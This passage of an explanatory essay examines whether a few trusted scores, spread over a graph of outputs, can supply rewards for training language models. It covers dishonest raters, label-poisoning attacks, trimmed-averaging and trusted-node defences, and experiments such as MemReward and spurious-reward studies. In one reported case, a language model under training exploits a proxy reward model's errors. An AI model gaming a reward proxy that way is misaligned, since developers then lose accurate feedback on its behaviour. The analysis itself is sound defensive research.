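Counting edges would not have identified node 3, since nodes 1, 2 and 3 have three each. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) makes the general point that standard measures of importance treat people with fixed opinions like everyone else, and so misjudge how far one person can sway a network. Harmonic influence is a better measure. *The harmonic influence in social networks and its distributed computation* (2016) defines it as the sum of everyone's final opinions when one person stays at 1 and the only other fixed influence pulls towards 0. With A and B both at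 0, it is 3.2 for nodes 1 and 3, 3 for node 2 and 2 for node 4. Developers can calculate these figures before any scores arrive and use them to decide which scores need a second, independent rater.

Raters who become harder to persuade over time take longer to give in to a liar, but their expected opinions end up the same unless their resistance grows too quickly. In Hunter and Zaman's model, a randomly chosen person posts a noisy but unbiased version of their opinion at each step, and followers who see the post move a fraction of the way towards it. That fraction can shrink with time and differ from person to person. Expected opinions still converge to the harmonic values if the smallest fraction at each step, summed over all steps, grows without limit. This covers people who give equal weight to every post they have ever seen, because their fractions shrink only like 1/t. If the fractions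 shrink like 1/t², their sum is finite, the theorem no longer applies, and first impressions can last.

### Raters who never settle

Opinions can keep fluctuating even when their expected values converge. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) analyse people who meet in pairs at random times. After a meeting, a free person moves a fraction θ of the way to the other's opinion, while stubborn agents never move. They prove that if stubborn agents with different opinions can influence a person, even indirectly, that person's opinion fluctuates forever. Its expected value still converges to the harmonic score.

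In the simplest case, one free rater sits between a liar fixed at 0 and an honest anchor fixed at 1, and the harmonic score is 1/2. But if θ is 1/2, the rater's opinion in the long run is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For other values of θ its variance is θ/(4(2 − θ)), so even a cautious rater with θ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.11. A developer who records the score at a single moment could get a very misleading figure. Averaging the rater's opinions over a long time removes the fluctuation, but the liar still pulls the average down to 1/2.

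The fluctuation can at least be a sign that raters with fixed scores disagree, though it doesn't show which of them is wrong. In this model, if all the stubborn agents who can influence a person agree, that person's opinion converges to theirs.

Acemoglu and colleagues also work out how a network's shape affects the spread of opinions. In a star, where everyone else is linked only to one central person, a liar at the centre wins over every free person even if an honest anchor sits at the edge. If both sit at the edge, every free person's expected opinion is halfway between theirs. In a "barbell", two equal groups are joined by a single link, everyone within a group is linked to everyone else in it, and each group contains one stubborn agent. With 100 people in all, a typical free person's expected opinion depends about 98% on the agent in their own group, so a liar would control one group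 and barely affect the other.

The opposite happens in "highly fluid" networks, where free people influence one another much faster than the stubborn agents influence them. Nearly all free people then have almost the same expected opinion, as happens when anchors are rare. Their actual opinions may still be far apart at any given moment, so they haven't necessarily reached a consensus.

How much a lie affects training depends on how it spreads through the graph of outputs. A lie that shifts every free score by the same amount cancels out within a group of free answers, as any constant bias does. A lie that stays inside one cluster raises or lowers that cluster relative to the others, and training responds to the difference. When clusters are well separated, one anchor per cluster can be enough, but a dishonest rater who sets that anchor then controls the whole cluster's scores.

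### Corrupted labels

Label propagation on real data has the same weakness. In *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2019) found that changing a few of the given labels can make a large share of the inferred labels wrong.

Some methods cope better with wrong labels than others. Robertson and colleagues flipped a fixed proportion of training labels to randomly chosen wrong classes. With 40% of the labels flipped on CIFAR-10, their method improved accuracy by 3.8% over Poisson learning. They attribute the robustness to a preliminary step that spreads each label over nearby nodes, which dilutes wrong labels among correct ones. Harmonic extension can't use this step while it holds labels fixed, because the spreading puts some label information on every node and so leaves no free nodes.

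The spreading also blurs correct labels. For two classes with the same number of labelled items, Robertson and colleagues' theorem guarantees a better worst-case bound only when more than a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a developer who expects one bad rater in fifty can't rely on it.

Random flips are also a much easier test than dishonesty, because independent errors partly cancel out, while coordinated errors may not. Methods that do well against random corruption may still fail against raters who coordinate or who target the ratings that most influence the scores.

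### Ignoring the extremes

Engineers who design networks of sensors and robots face a similar problem, because an attacker may take over some of the machines. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012) study a defence based on trimming in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*. Each honest machine assumes that at most F of its neighbours are dishonest. It ignores up to F of their scores above its own, starting with the highest, and up to F below its own, starting with the lowest. It then averages the remaining scores with its own.

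If the assumption about F is correct, trimming keeps every honest node within the range of the honest nodes' starting scores. A false score above that range could remain after trimming only if at least F other neighbours reported scores at least as high. Those neighbours would have to be dishonest too, so there would be more than F liars. Unlike clipping, trimming needs no agreed range, and its limits are tighter when the honest raters start close together.

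An honest anchor with an unusual score is indistinguishable from a dishonest rater. In the six-node graph with F = 1, suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 all have a score of 0.3. Node 1 ignores A because A's is the only score below its own, node 3 ignores B because B's is the only score above its own, and node 2 ignores the captured node 4, so no score changes. The same would happen with 0.8 or any other common score, so the starting scores determine the outcome and the trusted anchors have no effect on it.

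The uniqueness theorem fails for trimmed averaging. Its proof requires the difference between two solutions to be harmonic too, which depends on each node giving its neighbours fixed weights. With trimming, the scores determine which neighbours count, so a node's average may exclude one neighbour in the first solution and another in the second. The difference at that node then need not be an average of the differences at its neighbours. Superposition also fails, as it does for the p-Laplacian.

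Exempting A and B from trimming restores their influence, but in this graph it also strengthens the liar. If the liar reports any score c between 0 and 1, nodes 1, 2 and 3 can settle at c/2, c and (1 + c)/2. Node 2 discards node 1's score as too low and node 3's as too high, which leaves only the liar's. A change of 0.1 in the liar's score then moves node 2 by 0.1, compared with 0.05 under plain averaging.

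### How much redundancy does trimming need?

The six-node graph has too few edges for trimming to work. LeBlanc and colleagues prove exactly which fixed networks are safe when there are at most F dishonest nodes in total. Take any two groups of nodes that don't overlap, and call a node well connected if at least F + 1 of its neighbours lie outside its own group. The network is safe if, for every such pair of groups, at least one of these conditions holds:

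- every node in one of the two groups is well connected;
- the two groups together contain at least F + 1 well-connected nodes.

The honest nodes then always agree on a score within the range of their starting scores. In any network without this property, some choice of dishonest nodes and starting scores prevents agreement.

The condition implies that every node has at least 2F + 1 neighbours. A, B and node 4 have only one each, so the six-node graph is not safe against even one dishonest node. But having many neighbours is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, with F = 2, nine nodes form a group of four and a group of five. Each node is linked to all the others in its own group and to one or two in the other group. If the first group all start at one score and the second all start at another, every node ignores the other group's scores as extreme and no score ever changes, even though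 all nine nodes are honest.

LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check whether an existing network meets the condition, because it concerns every possible pair of groups. It is easier to build a safe network by starting with a small safe one and linking each new member to at least 2F + 1 existing members. Protecting against five liars takes at least 11 links per new member.

Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, consider the need for dense networks a serious limitation. They let nodes pass scores on through intermediaries, which makes some sparser networks safe without adding links. A dishonest intermediary can falsify the scores it passes on as well as its own, so the trimming has to remove every extreme score that the same F nodes could have produced. Their method still needs an assumed limit on the number of liars. The guarantee no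 longer holds if that limit is too low, and setting it too high makes the nodes discard useful scores.

Even in a safe network, a liar can choose an outcome inside the honest range. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network in which the honest nodes started with scores between 0 and 1, while a malicious node with more links than any other pushed for a score of 2. It pulled everyone to 2 under plain averaging but failed under trimming. Even with trimming, it had so many links that it could have led the others to any score between 0 and 1 by holding that score from the beginning. Trimming also slowed agreement, because each node used fewer of its neighbours' scores.

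All these guarantees concern agreement on a single score. That may suit a group of raters judging one output, but a reward model on a graph of outputs must give good and bad answers different scores. Trimming could still limit the effect of extreme lies there, but these theorems don't show that the resulting scores would be accurate.

### Trusted nodes within everyone's reach

Another defence gives every ordinary node a neighbour known to be honest. *Resilient Dynamic Average Consensus based on Trusted agents* (Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani, 2023) studies networks whose nodes are meant to track the average of measurements that may change over time. Some nodes are trusted, meaning that no attacker can compromise them, and these average only with one another. An ordinary node ignores any neighbour whose score falls outside the range spanned by its own score and those of its trusted neighbours.

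This works against any number of dishonest members, even if they send different false scores to different neighbours, and it doesn't require an estimate of how many there are. However, the trusted members must form a connected network among themselves, and every other member must have a link to at least one trusted member.

In the six-node graph, this would mean trusting nodes 1, 2 and 3, half the nodes, because A, B and node 4 can each be reached only through one of those three. Larger graphs need a smaller share. If every node has 20 neighbours, counting edges shows that a group of 200 raters needs at least 11 trusted members, which may be practical. A million outputs would need at least about 52,600 trusted scores, far more than the few hundred labels Meta's expert reviewers produce each week.

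Even where the method is practical, its usefulness is limited because every honest member ends up close to the average of the trusted members' measurements. In a graph of outputs, this would give all the outputs roughly the same grade. With raters judging one output, it would give a number that the developer could get by averaging the trusted raters' answers directly. The method is more useful for machines with no central coordinator than for a developer who can collect all the scores in one place.

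### Do people make use of raters they know to be honest?

These defences assume that honest participants follow a prescribed rule. In *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks*, Hajaj, Yu and colleagues (2018) tested how people behave when free to choose, with 556 participants playing 1,080 games. In each game, 20 regular players on a network had 60 seconds to agree on red or green and earned a bonus if they all did. Up to five hidden adversaries earned a larger bonus if the regular players failed. In some games, up to five of the regular players carried a mark showing their immediate neighbours that they were not adversaries.

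Without adversaries, the regular players reached agreement in 58% of games. Adversaries lowered this rate significantly, partly because of their positions in the network. In 34% of games with five adversaries, removing them would have split the regular players into disconnected groups, just as node 3 separates B from the rest of the six-node graph. When adversaries split the network this way, the regular players reached agreement in only 14–15% of games.

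Marking players as honest had an almost undetectable effect overall. But in games with five adversaries where neighbours could also message each other, having at least two marked players led to significantly more agreement than having none. Messaging raised the rate of agreement by 23.5% without adversaries, 35.1% with two and 54.5% with five.

The experiment differs from the anchor model in two ways that could explain the weak effect of trust. The marked players could change colour whenever they liked, so they didn't hold a fixed position for others to move towards. Neither colour was correct, so although the other players knew that a marked player shared their goal, that player had no special knowledge of the answer. Expert raters with fixed, well-founded scores might have more influence. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will give a rater more weight just because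 they know the rater is honest. Developers who rely on human raters to adjust to one another should test whether the raters do so, and let the trusted ones explain their scores.

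## Do a few labels suffice in experiments with language models?

*MemReward* comes closest to testing the averaging rule as a source of training rewards. When a fifth of the training questions had true rewards, using label propagation to estimate rewards for the rest raised the average test score from 75.67 to 75.97. With true rewards for every question, the score was 79.12. Other experiments gained more from few labels, but they used methods other than harmonic extension, and in two cases the gain looks much smaller when compared with results from random labels.

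### Questions, reasoning and answers as nodes

The MemReward team took 5,546 training questions from ten benchmarks in mathematics, question answering and programming. Each question came with a reference answer or a set of tests, so a computer could give right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. The team used these true rewards for 1,108 questions and withheld them for the others.

An initial language model wrote eight answers to each labelled question. In the graph, every question is a node with edges to the seven questions whose embeddings are most similar. Each answer's reasoning is a node attached to the question, and its final answer is a node attached to that reasoning. A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates the numbers stored at each node using those of its neighbours, then learned to predict the rewards of the labelled answers.

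The main training used Group Relative Policy Optimization. At each step the language model wrote eight new answers to each question in a batch. Answers to labelled questions received their true rewards. For any other question, the program attached the question and its answers to the graph, and the network predicted the chance that each answer was right. Predictions above 0.5 became rewards of 1, and all others became 0.

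Labelling a fifth of the questions takes many labels, and the team used true labels for another 2,217 questions to choose between saved versions of the model. Training ran for 410 steps with 128 questions per step and produced about 420,000 answers, so the labelled fifth received roughly 84,000 true rewards. A computer can grade that many answers automatically, using the same reference answer for every attempt at a question, but experts grading essays would have to read every one.

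### Ten more questions right

The following table gives the results for a model with three billion parameters, averaged over six runs. The last column shows the share of the gap between 75.67 and 79.12 that each method closed.

| Source of rewards for the other 80% | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (training on the labelled part only) | 75.67 | 0% |
| The language model's own confidence | 72.55 | Negative |
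| A language model fine-tuned to predict rewards | 75.72 | 1% |
| Vote among the nearest labelled questions | 75.97 | 9% |
| Label propagation | 75.97 | 9% |
| Learned graph network | 77.02 | 39% |
| True rewards | 79.12 | 100% |

On the 3,329 test questions, label propagation's gain of 0.30 percentage points amounts to ten more right answers, compared with 45 for the learned network and 115 for full labelling. Repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the runs were independent, the difference between two six-run averages has a standard error of about 0.43, so label propagation may not have helped at all. *MemReward* reports that the network reached 97.3% of the fully labelled score, but training on the labelled part alone already reached 95.6%.

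The graph may explain why label propagation did so little. An unlabelled question's eight answers connect to the rest of the graph only through the question itself, so they are dead ends, like node 4 in the six-node graph, and harmonic extension gives all eight the question's score. Group Relative Policy Optimization can't learn from eight equal rewards. If the team's label propagation used only these edges, it could estimate how often the model gets similar questions right, but not which of the model's answers to a given question are right.

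The learned network can separate the answers because it also uses the text of the reasoning and the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the seven nearest questions each had from zero to five correct answers out of eight. The network still classified all eight answers to the new question correctly.

The team reports that the seven nearest questions share a reward label about 80% of the time. The network's error rates on validation data imply that only about 24% of the answers there were right, so even two answers chosen at random would agree about 63% of the time, and a program that called every answer wrong would have 76% accuracy. On test questions, the vote among nearest neighbours predicted rewards with 77.5% accuracy and the learned network with 83.8%.

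The experiment also barely tested how harmonic extension spreads scores over long distances, because the program attached each new question directly to its seven most similar *labelled* questions. A random walk from a new question would therefore reach a labelled one in one step, and label propagation would do little more than average the nearest labels. This is consistent with its tie with the nearest-neighbour vote, although the two methods' scores on single benchmarks differed by up to 6.4 points. The flattening that occurs below the label-rate threshold would hardly arise in such a graph.

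Labelled and unlabelled questions also came from random splits of the same benchmarks, which favours any method based on similarity. So the result is evidence against spreading rewards between questions in this way, but it doesn't show how well harmonic extension would work on a graph that joins answers of similar quality.

### Coin tosses did nearly as well

The learned network looked more successful with a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters. The average score was 62.72 after training on the labelled part alone, 68.10 with the network's rewards added, and 70.47 with full labelling, so the network closed 69% of the gap between partial and full labelling. To test how much this gain depended on accurate predictions, the team flipped each predicted reward with a fixed probability and left the true rewards unchanged.

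| Chance of flipping a predicted reward | Average score | Difference from the labelled part alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.10 | +5.38 |
| 30% | 67.38 | +4.66 |
| 50% | 67.09 | +4.37 |
| 70% | 58.10 | −4.62 |
| 90% | 47.10 | −15.62 |

The row for 50% is the important one, because flipping a prediction half the time removes all information about the answer. The result is 1 with probability one half whatever the prediction was. Yet the model trained on these random results kept 4.37 of the 5.38 points, or 81% of the gain.

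The remaining 1.01 points are less than the standard deviation of 1.62 between runs with different random seeds, so the network's predictions may not have beaten coin tosses. If they did, they recovered about 30% of the 3.38 points between the coin-toss score of 67.09, which is the fairer baseline, and the score with full labelling.

*MemReward* attributes this robustness to the true rewards, which keep training on course, and to comparing eight answers at a time, which limits the effect of isolated mistakes as long as the predictions remain informative on the whole. The second explanation doesn't apply at 50%, where the predictions are no longer informative. The true rewards can't be the whole explanation either, because the run that scored 62.72 had the same true rewards.

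The extra questions may have helped, even with meaningless rewards, by reducing repetition. With the same batch size and number of steps, training on 1,108 questions repeats each of them about 47 times, compared with about nine times for the full set. A run that included the unlabelled questions but gave all their answers equal rewards would test this.

When more than 50% of the predictions were flipped, they tended to favour wrong answers, and the score dropped steeply. Training therefore did respond to the rewards, but bad rewards lowered the score far more than good ones raised it. A biased graph could do similar harm, since it repeats the same kind of mistake. The team studied only random flips and left systematic errors to future work.

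### Why might random rewards help?

MemReward uses models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and other researchers had already found that some Qwen models improve when rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics. True rewards raised its accuracy on 500 competition problems by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random, each with probability one half, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from the random and wrong-label rewards or got worse.

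Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing computer code that it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues show how this can happen in a later revision of the paper. Group Relative Policy Optimization limits how far one update can change the probability of an output, and these limits favour behaviour that was already common, even when the rewards carry no information.

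Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each of the same 500 problems. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, both rates were zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training on these with correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards made training unstable and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model's ability.

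Memorisation may be only part of the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) argues that random rewards can help beyond contaminated benchmarks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. The outcome depended strongly on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so a prompt can affect what a model gains from training even when the rewards are random. That would fit the idea that the extra questions themselves helped in MemReward.

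There is also evidence against learning from noise. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on purely random reference answers left a model below its starting point, and that contaminated training data had inflated earlier results. Grading against a random reference answer differs from a coin toss because it rejects almost every answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes the cause as still open, partly because the studies differ in prompts, models and training settings.

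These findings make MemReward's coin-toss result less surprising but don't fully explain it. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models benefit less from random rewards, and MemReward's noise test used a small model. Wu and colleagues found only marginal gains for a Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions, as MemReward's model had been.

Results on Llama models are better evidence that the predicted rewards carry useful information, because random rewards have mostly failed to improve those models. MemReward's network closed 48% of the gap with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 63% with an eight-billion-parameter one. But these results don't show how much of the gain came from extra questions, and they come from the learned network, not label propagation.

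The same limits apply to the team's tests on new tasks and other kinds of reward. When the network had learned from the ten original benchmarks and then supplied rewards on three others, it closed 92% of the gap with the three-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the rewards came from human preferences between two responses, it closed 29%. When they were grades between 0 and 1, based on how many words an answer shared with the reference, it closed 35%. This test is the closest to graded scores, but a count of matching words is a much simpler target than an expert's judgement. The team names graded expert assessment of mathematical proofs as future work.

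### Fifty thousand labels from five hundred

A much smaller number of trusted labels can be useful if a language model's representations already distinguish good answers from bad ones. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, start with 500 pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They run each answer through a language model and record its activations, the numbers the model computes internally, at the last token. They then train a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. The probe labels 50,000 more pairs by picking the answer with the higher value.

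The probe applies a single formula to every answer. Despite the title, it doesn't pass labels along edges, and it needn't reproduce the trusted labels. It resembles fitting a few smooth patterns, with the activations as the patterns, and it works only if one direction in the activations tracks quality across all the answers.

On HH-RLHF, a widely used set of conversations, the probe agreed with the human labels 57–62% of the time. Human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time, so the labels are noisy. Small language models that judged the pairs directly did no better than chance. On another set, Nectar, the probe reached about 75% agreement.

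The researchers then trained language models on the probe's labels with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Another language model judged the results on 500 prompts. Each cell below gives the percentages of prompts on which the probe-trained model won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Model | Against 500 true labels used directly | Against 50,000 true labels | Against 50,000 random labels |
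|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0 – 28.6 | 31.6 – 65.6 | 47.6 – 42.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0 – 37.6 | 24.0 – 67.0 | 36.0 – 32.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2 – 30.2 | 33.6 – 60.6 | 39.2 – 32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8 – 30.4 | 25.9 – 62.7 | 37.8 – 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6 – 30.4 | 17.0 – 63.0 | 25.8 – 29.2 |

With 500 trusted labels, four of the five models did better when the labels were used through the probe than when they were used directly, and for two the difference was clear. Using true labels for all 50,000 pairs worked much better still. Four models also did better with the probe than with 1,000 true labels used directly, but none did better with the probe than with 2,500. By this measure, the probe made 500 labels as useful as two to five times as many, which is a helpful reduction in the labels needed but far from a hundredfold one.

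The last column calls for more caution, because the probe-trained models beat those trained on random labels by at most 6.6 percentage points, and no gap is as large as twice its standard error. Yet the largest probe-trained model beat the model it started from by 71.1% to 19.1%. As with MemReward, much of the improvement may have come from training on more data, whatever the labels. In a small evaluation by four human annotators, however, the probe's labels clearly beat random ones.

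The results with IPO, another training method, are hard to interpret. On HH-RLHF, the largest model trained on the probe's labels beat the one trained on 50,000 true labels by 84.6% to 14.0%, but on Nectar it lost to the one trained on random labels by 84.8% to 7.6%. Since a model trained on random labels can win by that much, beating the model trained on true labels is only weak evidence that the probe's labels are good.

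Galatolo and Beloucif also found that a model's activations can lose the distinctions that a group of raters cares about. For preferences collected from people of many cultural backgrounds, the activations for preferred and rejected answers lay further apart in the original model than in the version trained to be a helpful assistant. A developer using harmonic extension could rely on the same activations to decide which outputs share an edge. If the graph were built from the wrong version of the model, harmonic extension might spread scores from five hundred anchors among outputs that the trusted raters would judge very differently.

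Self-training also extends human labels without a graph. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on 43,750 human-labelled comparisons, a sixteenth of those available. The model then labelled the remaining pairs and trained on the labels it was at least 80% confident in. It did this three times. Its accuracy on a benchmark for reward models rose from 68.8% to 84.2%, compared with 86.2% when trained on all the human labels. In MemReward, training on the language model's own confidence lowered the score, but the 2024 experiment started with far more human labels.

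### One small step of averaging

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, do average labels over a graph, but only slightly. They study how a strong model can learn from a weaker one's labels, some of which are wrong. A classifier first picks out the questions that the strong model can probably answer, and for those the strong model supplies its own labels. Each remaining question keeps its weak label after one round of smoothing:

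new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels in the graph

The average gives more weight to questions with similar embeddings. Smoothing raised accuracy from 90.23% to 90.60% on science questions, from 83.11% to 83.39% on yes-or-no questions, and from 83.12% to 83.85% on reading comprehension. On all three tasks, removing both the classifier and the strong model's own labels lowered accuracy more than removing the smoothing did.

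The gains are consistent but could hardly have been large. Each weak label acts as a soft anchor with nine times the weight of all the question's neighbours combined, and the calculation stops after one round. Since labels lie between 0 and 1, that round can move a label by at most 0.1, so only weak labels between about 0.44 and 0.56 could cross the midpoint.

The design also has no trusted raters. The fixed labels come from the strong model, so its mistakes can spread to similar questions. The experiment supports a little smoothing of noisy labels, but it can't show whether a few correct scores could determine many others.

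### Graded scores from a scarce expert

Most of these experiments use right-or-wrong labels or comparisons. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use graded scores for work that no program can check. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. In place of a human expert, a stronger language model wrote detailed comments on an output and then scored it. When it scored the same story repeatedly out of 100, the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

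Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. The alternatives used a weaker language model as a proxy, which scored most outputs and learned from the expert's occasional feedback. The table shows how much each alternative improved the expert's score, compared with direct training.

| How the proxy learned | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
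| From scoring guides based on the expert's feedback | 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert scores | 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on the expert's comments and scores | 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Even the scoring guides for stories required about 3,000 expert-scored outputs. Most were used to choose among guides and to check whether training had begun to go wrong. Just getting a clean measurement of the correlation between the proxy and the expert took on the order of 1,000.

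Scores without comments worked much worse. For the stories, Ye and Benton trained one proxy only to predict the expert's score, starting with 20,000 scored outputs and adding 10,000 at each update. Within 200 training steps of every update, the language model had begun to exploit the proxy's mistakes, and the expert's scores fell behind the proxy's. A proxy trained on the same amount of data with comments was far more robust. Harmonic extension also uses only the scores. It works differently from that proxy, so it might fail differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that graded scores alone are enough.

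In this experiment, having the expert review the outputs on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most, or on which the proxy disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than picking outputs at random. The researchers tried this only for the five to ten examples that go into a scoring guide, so the result doesn't refute the theory of anchor placement. It does suggest that uncertainty is a less reliable basis for choosing outputs when the theory's assumptions don't hold.

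The outputs also change during training, and the proxy agreed less with the expert as they did. But MemReward's network stayed 75–77% accurate over 410 steps without updates, although it was tested with right-or-wrong rewards and a steady supply of true rewards. Its accuracy can also be misleading. The model answered about 77% of test questions correctly by the end of training, so calling every answer right would have been about as accurate.

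Harmonic extension cannot produce a free score above the highest anchor score, which is a problem when the language model changes during training. Direct training raised the average expert score for stories by 39 points, so the highest score among anchors scored before training could soon be too low a limit for later stories. The error bound would also grow if later stories lay further from the anchors. New anchors would address both problems but require more trusted scores. In one of the economical versions of Ye and Benton's fine-tuning method, the expert scored 9,000 stories at the start and another 4,500 after every 500 training steps.
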